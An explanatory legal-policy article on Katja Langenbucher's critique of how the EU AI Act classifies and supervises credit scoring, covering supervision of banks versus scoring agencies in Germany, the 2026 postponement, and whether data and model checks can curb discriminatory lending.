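# Katja Langenbucher on the EU AI Act's high-risk classification of credit scoring

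## Credit scoring as a high-risk use under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes no specific duties on most AI systems. Companies may sell and use "high-risk" systems only if they meet a long list of requirements. High-risk systems include software that assesses whether a private person is likely to repay a loan.

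Since 2021, Katja Langenbucher, professor of private, commercial and banking law at Goethe University Frankfurt, has used credit scoring as a test of whether the Act works. She argues that it puts banks and the agencies that compute credit scores under different supervisors, that its checks on data and models may not prevent discrimination, and that it gives borrowers few enforceable rights. All three criticisms depend on how lenders assess people and on what the high-risk classification requires, and of whom.

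### How lenders score borrowers

A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it must estimate this from other information. In undated lecture slides titled *AI Credit Underwriting and Scoring*, Langenbucher sums up the older practice as the "3 Cs" of capital, capacity and character. Langenbucher (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* that lenders turned to statistics in the 1930s, when they began to correlate applicants' attributes with defaults on earlier loans.

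The classic tool for this is logistic regression. The lender takes a file of old loans, with facts about each borrower (income, debts, late payments) and a note of whether the loan went bad. The method finds the weight for each fact that best fits this record. For a new applicant, the weighted facts add up to one figure, which yields a probability of default p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

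Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is the weight given to that fact. A scorecard expresses the same sum in points, and the total is the credit score. In many countries, specialised agencies calculate these scores for lenders. Germany's Schufa, for example, uses personal data, payment history and contractual compliance, as Langenbucher noted in *A European regulation of credit scoring?* (2021).

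Machine learning changes how credit scores are calculated, because a model can learn from data that two facts together predict something that neither predicts alone. Digital records also let lenders use "alternative data", meaning anything beyond the usual financial records, such as the brand of a phone, typing errors in text messages or the time someone takes to fill in a form. The German company Kreditech found that a particular font on an applicant's device was an important predictor. The font turned out to come from an online gambling site. Langenbucher also cites Tobias Berg and colleagues' study of an e-commerce company, in which ten such variables gave good predictions. The difference in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile.

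She argues for such methods because they can help people with little credit history. A recent immigrant may have no local credit record, but a lender can still consider data about their phone, perhaps their degree, and how they fill in forms. According to research that Langenbucher cites, a traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 who received loans through the US online lender Upstart. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Upstart approved applicants with low scores twice as often as a hypothetical comparison lender would have. Although both comparisons use modelled lending decisions rather than a real competitor's, both suggest that Upstart lends to people with low scores whom a traditional lender would reject.

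Langenbucher also uses Upstart to illustrate the danger. A US advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, submitted three loan applications with the same degree, job and income that differed only in the applicant's college. The applicants from Howard University, a historically Black college, and New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving one, faced higher fees and interest than the applicant from New York University. Langenbucher offers two explanations, which the test cannot distinguish. The model may have picked up real differences in default risk caused by discrimination elsewhere, or it may have relied on old patterns that no longer matched the facts.

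Langenbucher also worries about opacity. In *AI-based credit default risk assessments require regulation* (2023), she called the borrower's position "Kafkaesque". Applicants do not know which data count, and lenders have reason not to tell them, because a customer who learns that a dating app lowers the score will delete the app, and the variable then loses its predictive value.

### Why credit is a test case

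In December 2021 Langenbucher gave an online talk called "AI as a Product? Algorithmic Credit Scoring as a Test Case for Regulation". According to the organiser's summary, the University of Hamburg's *#3 NAIL Research Seminar* (2021), she described the economic opportunities and the risks to fundamental rights, and argued that the European approach was failing to regulate the industry effectively. Ten days earlier she had sat on a panel about the digitalisation of finance at the ECB's legal conference (ECB, 2021).

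The EU modelled the Act on its product safety rules, as The Global Legal Post's *European Union* guide also explains. Under such rules, a manufacturer identifies the hazards of a product such as a kettle, tests it against technical standards, keeps the paperwork and declares that it conforms. This works well when the hazard is physical and an engineer can measure it. But credit scoring is on the high-risk list because it can harm fundamental rights, above all through discrimination. Whether a refused loan violates anyone's rights depends on how the lender treats comparable people and on its business reasons.

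In January 2023, writing about the draft Act, Langenbucher observed that credit scoring systems are classed as high-risk because of the borrower's situation, yet the rules address only the system's developer and user. In her 2025 chapter, which took account of the final text, she raised the practical difficulty that supervisors must quantify a violation of fundamental rights, including the balance against competing rights, before a company can manage the risk of one. The second point still holds, but the first now needs qualifying because the adopted Act contains a fundamental rights impact assessment and a right to an explanation, neither of which was in the 2021 proposal.

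### What point 5(b) covers

Point 5(b) of Annex III to the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, gives the reasons: credit scores determine access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and they may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" or create new ones. The matching recital in the 2021 proposal used nearly the same wording, but the final text adds gender to the examples of discrimination.

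The best guide so far to the details of the classification is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which it put out for consultation in May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not bind the courts either.

Point 5(b) applies to AI systems "intended to be used" for credit assessment. The intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, contracts and advertising, and credit assessment need only be one of several listed purposes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding lending in the terms of service does not help a company whose sales material promotes that use.

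The system must either "evaluate the creditworthiness" of people or "establish their credit score". The European Commission interprets creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A score may be a number, a ranking or a label. Either activity is enough, so an agency that computes scores but never lends is covered. The people must be "natural persons", which excludes ratings of companies.

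The Commission's draft narrows this in two ways. It excludes software that only sets prices, even if that software relies on data from a credit assessment, but covers systems that assess and price in one process. In 2023 Langenbucher warned that AI can pick out inexperienced or desperate borrowers as customers for expensive loans. A lender that does this in a separate pricing system would escape the listing. The draft also limits point 5(b) to "essential" services, which include mortgages and ordinary consumer credit but not premium credit cards, holiday loans or margin credit for securities trading. The provider has to prove that its system serves only non-essential purposes.

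Point 5(b) makes an exception for systems mainly intended to detect financial fraud, such as a tool that spots forged income statements. The exception holds even when the result later feeds into the credit assessment. It does not cover checks against money laundering, but these fall outside point 5(b) anyway unless the lender links them to credit assessment.

The 2021 proposal had no fraud exception, but it exempted systems that small-scale providers put into service for their own use, on the grounds that such systems had little impact and that borrowers could go elsewhere. The legislators dropped this exemption, so a small fintech lender that builds its own scoring model has to comply. This fits the rationale of recital 58 better, because an unfair refusal harms the applicant no less when the lender is small.

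### Why the general exemption rarely helps

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares an assessment. The European Commission gives the example of software that translates applications for public benefits, which fall under a neighbouring listing.

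A credit score does not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, because a listed system is always high-risk if it "performs profiling of natural persons", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including predictions about economic situation, reliability or behaviour. This closely matches what credit scoring does. A bank could still claim the exemption for a tool that sorts incoming documents, but the provider would have to record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, a duty that legislators simplified in 2026 but kept.

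### Are simple scorecards AI at all?

A lender has a better chance of avoiding the high-risk rules by arguing that its scoring system is not an "AI system", since the Act covers only those. Article 3(1) requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A scorecard whose points a credit committee set by hand does not qualify. Scorecards that banks fit to past loans by logistic regression are harder to classify, and they are still common.

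Bertuzzi reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that a dispute between European Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the Commission's guidance. The published *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Under the guidelines, long use of a method is a sign that it does not go beyond basic data processing. In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2605130003*, a submission to the Bundestag's lobby register, German banks and insurers welcomed this as a clear exclusion of regression from the Act.

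The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagreed as soon as the guidance appeared. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the passage concerns only systems that speed up optimisation, that regression used to decide about people remains covered, and that the age of a method is irrelevant. The ICCL has the better case on the wording, because elsewhere in the same guidelines the European Commission describes supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled examples, which includes fitting a scorecard to past defaults. But the Commission named regression in the passage even though it knew that credit scoring was the contested case.

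The May 2026 drafts do not settle whether regression counts as AI. The European Commission refers readers to its 2025 guidelines for the definition, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Until it does, a lender that keeps using regression can argue that none of the high-risk duties apply to it, although a fitted scorecard can also absorb past discrimination from its data.

### Who must do what

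Suppose a scoring agency builds a machine-learning model and licenses it to a bank, which runs it on its loan applicants. The agency is the "provider". It must manage risks, check the training data, and design the model for accuracy and human oversight. It must also write technical documentation and instructions, ensure that the system keeps logs, and run a quality management system.

The agency must then carry out a conformity assessment. For credit systems, Article 43 prescribes internal control, meaning the agency's own staff check the model and its documentation against the Act's requirements. No outside body reviews the result before the sale. The agency signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. Afterwards it has to monitor the model's performance, correct faults and report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body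 that enforces the Act.

The bank is the "deployer". Under Article 26 it must follow the agency's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant. It has to keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using such a system. (Banks may meet some of these duties through their existing banking rules.)

Article 27 also requires the bank to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the model. The bank must describe where in its lending process the model will operate, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe who will oversee the model and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not have to show the assessment to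 applicants. Most private companies have this duty only if they provide public services, but it applies to credit and to life and health insurance regardless.

The bank can also become the provider if it puts its own name on the model, modifies it substantially, or turns a system built for another purpose into a credit-scoring tool.

Often, though, an agency keeps its model and sells only the score. The European Commission's draft treats the agency as the deployer in this case, even though someone else uses the score to decide. The agency, already the provider, would therefore also have to write the Article 27 assessment, though it may not know the bank's minimum score or what else the bank considers. The bank would have no deployer's duties for the agency's model. If it fed the score into its own AI system, it would take on those duties for that system.

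### The move to December 2027

All of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms from the published text that the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* cites the new Article 113 for this date. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 27 is in Section 3, so the bank's impact assessment is postponed along with the agency's duties.

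The legislators explained in the regulation's second recital that the technical standards telling providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment frameworks, and that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. Industry had pressed for a delay. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, called it the highest priority.

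Consumer groups objected from the start. When the Commission presented its plans in November 2025, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called them a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes his warning that a biased model could cost someone a loan "without their knowledge or consent". Norwood was criticising a package that also loosened limits on the use of personal data, so his warning was not only about the delay. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the delay the most consequential change in the law but acknowledges that the stricter rules for credit scoring survived.

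The case for delay is weaker for credit scoring than for many other systems, because a shortage of approved assessment bodies does not delay a scoring agency that assesses itself. The missing standards are still an obstacle, since without them the agency has to work out alone what counts as, for example, sufficiently unbiased training data.

The delay can also exempt systems for longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), systems already in service when the rules begin to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's overview, the new deadline now sets this cut-off. An agency that launches a scoring model in November 2027 can therefore use it to rate borrowers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

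## Banks and scoring agencies under different supervisors

When the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the authority that enforces them will depend on what kind of company built or uses the model. In Germany, the financial supervisor will oversee a bank's scoring model, while the regulator of the telecoms and energy networks will oversee the same model at a scoring agency. Langenbucher objected to this split in December 2021, eight months after the Commission published its proposal.

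### The argument of December 2021

Langenbucher started with a problem unrelated to AI. The US has regulated scoring agencies since the 1970s, but in Germany, she wrote, only general trade and data protection rules covered Schufa. She called this a regulatory gap in the German version of the article, *Zur Regulierung des Kreditscoring* (2021).

She saw the proposed AI Act as an implicit first step towards closing it, since agencies that used AI would have to comply. But the Act is horizontal, meaning it sets one set of rules for AI in every industry. The proposal covered only the risks to fundamental rights that arise from AI, whereas a sectoral law on credit scoring could have covered everything that can go wrong with a score, from how agencies collect data to how they correct errors.

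The proposal put banks' AI systems under banking supervisors. It also presumed that a bank met some of its duties under the AI Act if it followed the governance rules in Article 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive, one of the EU's main banking laws. Langenbucher thought banking supervisors would probably add detail through their own guidance. Scoring agencies are not banks, so the presumption did not cover them, and new AI authorities would supervise them. Because those authorities would also deal with medical devices, self-driving cars and criminal justice algorithms, she expected their standards to differ significantly from the banking supervisors'. Data protection authorities and anti-discrimination bodies would also be involved.

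Langenbucher predicted legal uncertainty and weaker enforcement of consumer protection, and proposed using the AI Act as an opportunity to regulate scoring agencies. She kept to the sectoral approach in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (2023), arguing that anti-discrimination law in the EU and the US is poorly suited to algorithmic lending and that the debate should turn to better financial regulation.

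In 2021, the weak point in Langenbucher's argument was her prediction that the two kinds of authority would diverge. Both would apply the same articles of the same law, and she had no examples of divergence because the AI authorities did not yet exist.

### What the legislators changed

The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps the split. Under Article 74(6), the national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the AI Act against it if the AI system is directly connected with the institution's financial services. This condition, which the proposal lacked, covers a bank's credit model but not its recruitment software. Article 74(7) lets a member state choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. Under the same paragraph, bank supervisors are to report relevant information to the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks.

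A country can still put banks and scoring agencies under the same supervisor. Member states choose the authority for companies outside the financial sector, so a government could assign scoring agencies to its financial supervisor. It could also use the exception in Article 74(7) to put banks under its AI authority.

Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting their models. Under the proposal, a bank that followed the banking rules on governance was presumed to have met this duty in full. Article 17(4) of the final text extends this presumption to other financial institutions with governance duties under EU law, but excludes managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it after launch and reporting serious incidents. Banks must meet the AI Act's own requirements on these points, as scoring agencies must.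 Under Article 26(5), financial institutions that use a system meet their duty to monitor it by following their financial governance rules.

The final Act removed one difference between banks and scoring agencies. The proposal would have made the conformity assessment of a bank's credit model part of the "supervisory review and evaluation process", in which banking supervisors regularly examine a bank's risks, governance and capital. The final Article 43 contains no such link, so banks and agencies both assess their own models. This treats the two more equally, but it also removes the outside check that the proposal planned for banks.

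### One model in Germany

Suppose a German bank and a scoring agency own identical copies of a machine-learning model. The bank scores its own loan applicants, and the agency sells scores to lenders. Each has assessed its copy and declared that it conforms to the AI Act.

Germany settled who checks them afterwards in a law of July 2026, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Section 2(3) makes BaFin, the financial supervisor, responsible for AI systems that are directly connected with a regulated financial activity and are sold or used by one of 25 listed types of firm. The list includes banks, payment institutions, crowdfunding platforms and insurers, but not scoring agencies. Section 2(1) makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, responsible for every case that the law does not assign to someone else. Simmons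 & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* calls this residual competence. The law does not mention Schufa, but Schufa's scoring business fits none of the 25 types, so the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for it.

BaFin will therefore check the bank's copy, and the Bundesnetzagentur will check the agency's. BaFin has announced that it will review a sample of AI applications, and Retail Banker International reports that BaFin's checks will include credit assessments. In its announcement, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) gave workers' management, critical infrastructure and education as examples of its areas of responsibility and did not mention credit.

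Langenbucher was roughly right about the generalist authority. The existing product authorities will keep responsibility for medical devices, but an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur will oversee AI in policing, border management and the courts.

If the bank licenses the agency's model, BaFin is responsible for the system because the bank "uses" it. BaFin can then examine how the bank runs the model and arguably the model itself, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the agency that built it. If the agency sells only scores, the bank is not a deployer under the Commission's draft guidelines, so BaFin has nothing to enforce. On this reading, a bank can change which authority supervises its scoring by buying scores instead of licensing the model.

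In section 5, the German legislators created a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to try to keep the two authorities' standards consistent. The centre advises other authorities on request and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in several sectors, but it has no power under section 5 to overrule BaFin. Nobody can yet say whether the two authorities' standards will diverge, because neither has had to apply the high-risk duties.

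In Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), the German banking associations objected that the bill would also split supervision within banks, by putting their personnel software under the Bundesnetzagentur. They asked for BaFin to supervise all AI in banks, but the final law still limits BaFin to AI connected with regulated financial activity.

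In *Artificial intelligence*, Langenbucher (2024) had welcomed a role for BaFin as a departure from the Act's horizontal approach, though she warned again that scoring agencies would remain outside BaFin's supervision. She also questioned whether BaFin is independent enough. The Act requires an independent authority, but the finance ministry has legal and technical oversight of BaFin. She recommended an independent unit within BaFin in the short term and possibly a separate digital authority later. Section 2 of the German law creates an independent chamber only at the Bundesnetzagentur, and the chamber's tasks do not include credit scoring.

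### What the banking supervisors concluded

Langenbucher expected banking supervisors to develop standards for AI in lending. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021*, the ECB asked the legislators to state clearly that it was not a market surveillance authority responsible for enforcing the Act. It explained that it supervises banks to keep them sound, whereas market surveillance protects individuals whom an AI system could harm.

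The ECB also objected to the proposed link with the supervisory review, because much of a conformity assessment, such as checking the training data or reducing bias, has little to do with a bank's soundness. The timing was also a problem, since a bank must assess a model before using it and the supervisor reviews the bank afterwards. The ECB suggested that other authorities supervise these matters and that the EU consider creating its own AI authority. The final text is in line with the ECB's two main objections. Article 74(6) refers to "national" authorities, and the link to the supervisory review is gone.

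An EU authority could also have met Langenbucher's objection if it supervised both scoring agencies and banks. The ECB cited the principle of "same activity, same risks, same supervision" when discussing the supervision of banks, but the principle would support her case if it were applied to credit scoring, whether by banks or agencies.

The ECB returned to the subject in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026*, on the Commission's proposal to amend the Act. It welcomed the presumption for banks but pointed out that, although a bank can meet some AI Act duties by following banking rules, the supervisor who checks compliance with those rules does not look for breaches of the AI Act. The ECB also cannot pass on what it finds, because its secrecy rules allow this only where EU law explicitly permits it. It therefore asked for a legal basis to share information with market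 surveillance authorities, who would otherwise have to repeat investigations.

The ECB also described a conflict within a single bank. Large banks may use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. Banking law requires these models to play an essential role in approving loans, so they are closely tied to the credit-scoring models. A banking supervisor could demand a change to the capital model, and the market surveillance authority could demand a conflicting change to the scoring model, probably at a different time. The ECB acknowledged that even good information exchange would not completely solve this problem.

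This supports Langenbucher's prediction better than anything she could cite in 2021, because it comes from a supervisor and explains how conflicting demands could arise. But it concerns two laws that apply to one bank, while she was worried about two authorities applying one law to competing businesses. The ECB's two opinions deal with credit institutions and do not cover the supervision of scoring agencies. The ECB comes closest in the 2021 opinion, where it notes that supervisors remain responsible for the risks of functions that a bank outsources. That may let them look at an agency's model, but only at the risk it poses to the bank.

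The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common rules for banking supervision, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it found no significant contradictions, though the firm cautions that this does not mean the two will work together smoothly. The finding should reassure banks that they can obey both sets of rules, but it has no bearing on Schufa, which is not subject to banking law.

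The European Parliament's resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), adopted in the same month, backed financial authorities as enforcers for high-risk systems but warned that supervisors' differing legal interpretations could fragment the single market. Parliament rejected new legislation as a remedy, arguing that sectoral law mostly covers current uses of AI and that more rules would add complexity. That may be true of banks, but scoring agencies are subject to very little sectoral law, as Langenbucher pointed out.

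### The under-regulated profiler

By March 2025 Langenbucher had shifted her emphasis from the supervisors to the law they enforce. Her *Financial Profiling* describes scoring agencies as "profilers", intermediaries between a bank and a borrower who knows more about their own finances than the bank does. A profile helps the bank search for good borrowers and helps borrowers signal that they can repay.

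Langenbucher argued that the law mostly regulates the bank because the bank makes the decision, even though the profile often determines the outcome. Data protection law treats profiling mainly as a step towards an automated decision and hardly regulates profiling itself. In her view, the AI Act changes this because it also imposes duties on profilers that develop or deploy AI. She still saw no comprehensive regulation of profilers and called for more attention to the issue.

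This describes the adopted Act better than the 2021 article does. An agency that sells AI-based scores now has a provider's duties, whatever its customers do. The gap is narrower but remains, because the AI Act does not require agencies to obtain a licence, sets no general rules on which unpaid bills they may record, and might not cover agencies that use only logistic regression.

### Germany's new section 37a

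Germany has since filled part of this gap through data protection law. In February 2024 the government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, partly in response to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on Schufa's scores. Schufa welcomed the draft as a secure legal framework in an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024). The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025. The next coalition attached a revised version of section 37a to its law on consumer credit.

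The Bundestag passed it on 17 April 2026 and set 20 November 2026 as the date of its entry into force. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), companies may not calculate a score from:

- sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin
- age, gender or name
- personal data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
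- addresses

Scorers may use other personal data only if they can show, using a recognised statistical method, that it is relevant to the prediction. Agencies that score people's ability and willingness to pay may consider an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, such as when a court has confirmed it, or when the creditor has sent two written reminders and warned that an agency could record the debt, and the debtor has not disputed it. Scorers must explain their scores on request.

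Langenbucher had already expressed doubts about banning inputs in her December 2021 article, before the draft. She wrote that deleting a variable such as gender often does not help, because an AI model will also have given weight to variables that correlate with it, such as height, first names, search terms and part-time work. Removing all of them makes the model less accurate. Section 37a bans names but allows the other three if the company can show that they are relevant. It also bans account data, although her article had described recurring payments and purchasing behaviour as useful for building profiles.

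The digital trade association Bitkom (2026) also objected to the bans, above all the absolute ban on address and account data, and argued that the draft would fail to create legal certainty. One uncertainty arises because section 37a adds a new exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions, alongside the existing ones for consent and contractual necessity. A lender that relies on consent could argue that the conditions of section 37a do not bind it.

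Even so, section 37a comes closer than the AI Act to what Langenbucher asked for in 2021, because it regulates scoring as an activity and applies to both banks and agencies. The data protection authorities of the German states enforce it, and they already supervise scoring agencies, as the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) confirms. Schufa will therefore answer to the authority in Hesse for the data in its scores and to the Bundesnetzagentur for any AI that calculates them. The bans in section 37a apply to both logistic regressions and neural networks, so Schufa cannot avoid them by arguing that its model is not AI.

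## Whether checks on data and models can prevent discriminatory lending

Recital 58 of the AI Act gives discrimination as a reason for classifying credit scoring as high-risk, but the Act does not ban discriminatory lending. The legislators left that ban to other laws and instead required providers to check their data and models. Langenbucher pointed this out about an October 2022 draft in her February 2023 working paper, *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, and the adopted Act takes the same approach. Whether it works depends on how well discrimination law can deal with algorithms, and on whether the checks can prevent the discrimination that the law does not.

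### The law that the Act relies on

A lender discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. The characteristic need not be the only reason, and statistical differences between groups do not justify the treatment. Even if women defaulted more often than men, a lender could not charge all women a risk premium. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women on actuarial grounds.

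Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the standard example, an employer that treats part-time staff worse disadvantages women if most of its part-timers are women. The claimant must name the criterion and show the disadvantage, for which she can use statistics. The employer must then justify the criterion. A lender would say that it needs to predict defaults, and the claimant could answer that another method predicts them equally well with less harm.

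Langenbucher argued that the older EU directives on race and sex rarely cover loans, because they concern goods and services that are open to anyone regardless of personal circumstances. The Consumer Credit Directive of October 2023 added a ban on discrimination in consumer lending. The proposal she analysed did not say whether the ban covered indirect discrimination, but she thought it probably did.

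### How a model learns to discriminate

A machine-learning model learns to identify good borrowers from data on past borrowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, Langenbucher describes two ways this can go wrong. One is "historical bias", where the model learns from a time when some people faced obstacles that have since disappeared. If unmarried women once struggled to get credit, the model may still count it against an applicant that she is an unmarried woman.

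"Majority bias" arises because the model gives most weight to traits that were typical of successful borrowers. If most of them rarely moved house, the model gives a lower score to everyone who moves often, including someone whose well-paid job requires it.

The record of defaults can mislead too. Langenbucher gives the example of a group that lenders have often talked into overpriced loans. Some of its members defaulted only because the interest was so high, but the model treats them like people who failed to repay an ordinary loan. The model also never learns from wrongful refusals, because rejected applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid.

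### What happens when a lender deletes a variable

Langenbucher objects to banning inputs because a model can rely on correlated variables instead. This overlap between variables is called "redundant encoding". The same objection applies when a lender chooses to delete a suspicious variable.

In an invented example, a lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men work part-time. According to the lender's records, 12% of part-timers and 4% of full-timers default, and within each group women and men default at the same rate. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, so it rejects all the part-timers.

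It then deletes part-time work from the data. The model still has data on when people shop, use their phones and travel. Together these variables form a pattern that fits 90% of the part-timers but also 5% of the full-timers. Of the people who fit the pattern, 10.9% default, compared with 4.3% of everyone else, so the model rejects everyone who fits it.

| Model | Women rejected | Men rejected | Gap |
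|---|---|---|---|
| With part-time work | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Without part-time work | 390 | 135 | 255 |

The correlated variables restore 85% of the gap. The lender also rejects 75 full-timers it would previously have accepted. A model with only a few inputs would restore less of the gap, but lenders adopt machine learning because it can use many inputs. If the lender kept deleting variables, the model would lose accuracy, which, as Langenbucher noted in January 2023, would reduce the benefit for people whom traditional scoring overlooks.

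France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (2026), which calls leaving out sensitive variables "largely obsolete" because AI models can reconstruct the information. Langenbucher's 2025 chapter applies the same reasoning to the Consumer Credit Directive, whose ban on using data from social networks could prove "toothless" if other variables carry the same information.

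### Why a claimant struggles to name the criterion

Suppose one of the 390 rejected women sues. She cannot blame part-time work, because the model no longer includes it. If she blames the hours at which she shops, the lender can rerun the model without them and may well reject her again based on the remaining variables. Langenbucher wrote in 2023 that courts had not dealt with variables that do harm only in combination. She may not even find out which variables the model uses, since lenders treat them as trade secrets and EU law has no equivalent of American pre-trial discovery.

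The claimant could argue that the whole model is the neutral criterion. A court would then have to ask what would have happened without the model. If the lender has automated the entire process, there is nothing to compare the model with. If a loan officer took part, the claimant must show that the officer alone would probably have treated women better.

Langenbucher opposes dropping the requirement to name a criterion, because lenders would then have to justify every gap their models produce, even where a human would have produced a larger one. They would also be held responsible for past discrimination they did not cause.

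Other scholars want to extend the definition of direct discrimination, which is much harder for a lender to justify than indirect discrimination. Langenbucher objects that one such proposal, made in 2022 by Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues, lacks a clear benchmark. She worries most about a lender that knows its model may find stand-ins for sex on its own but keeps using it because it is profitable. She argues that if this knowledge alone made the lender liable, more precise models would be more likely to be illegal, because they also reveal more of the real differences in risk between groups.

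### The case for quality control

These difficulties are the best argument for the Act's approach. The Act makes the provider check its model before anyone applies, whereas a lawsuit comes after the refusal and depends on an applicant who suspects discrimination and is willing to go to court. The provider also has the data to compare thousands of results, so it can notice a gap between groups without first identifying the variable responsible. It has a commercial reason to look, too, since a model that rejects good borrowers loses lenders business.

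Langenbucher accepts much of this. In January 2023 she called quality control a core component of any future regulation of credit scoring. One of her reasons was that AI may disadvantage groups that discrimination law does not protect, such as people who rarely update their software. But she doubts that the checks will find and remove enough of the bias.

### What the Act requires of a credit model

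Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the requirements as amended in July 2026. Under Article 9, the invented lender, as provider of its own model, must identify the risk that the model disadvantages women and reduce it through design as far as technically feasible. It must test the model against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Article 9 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Credit providers assess their own systems, so the lender makes the first judgement. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require an outside assessor instead.

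Article 10 requires the lender to examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to prevent and mitigate them. The draft of Article 10 that Langenbucher analysed listed only the examination. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This last standard does not help against historical bias, because a complete and accurate record of an unequal past can meet it.

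Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. Bank staff must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much and override its output. This could help the applicant who moves often for a good job, but it does little about the gap between women and men, because a loan officer who handles one application at a time cannot see that gap.

Article 15 requires the model to be appropriately accurate, and the provider of a model that keeps learning must limit the risk that biased results feed back into it. But a model can be accurate overall and still perform badly for recent immigrants, on whom it has little data. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers how well the system works for specific groups, though only "when appropriate".

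### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider cannot directly measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity. The 2024 Act therefore made an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which keeps nearly the same conditions. Providers may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

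The Commission had proposed replacing strict necessity with simple necessity. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict test, as National Law Review reported. The legislators kept the strict test but extended the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

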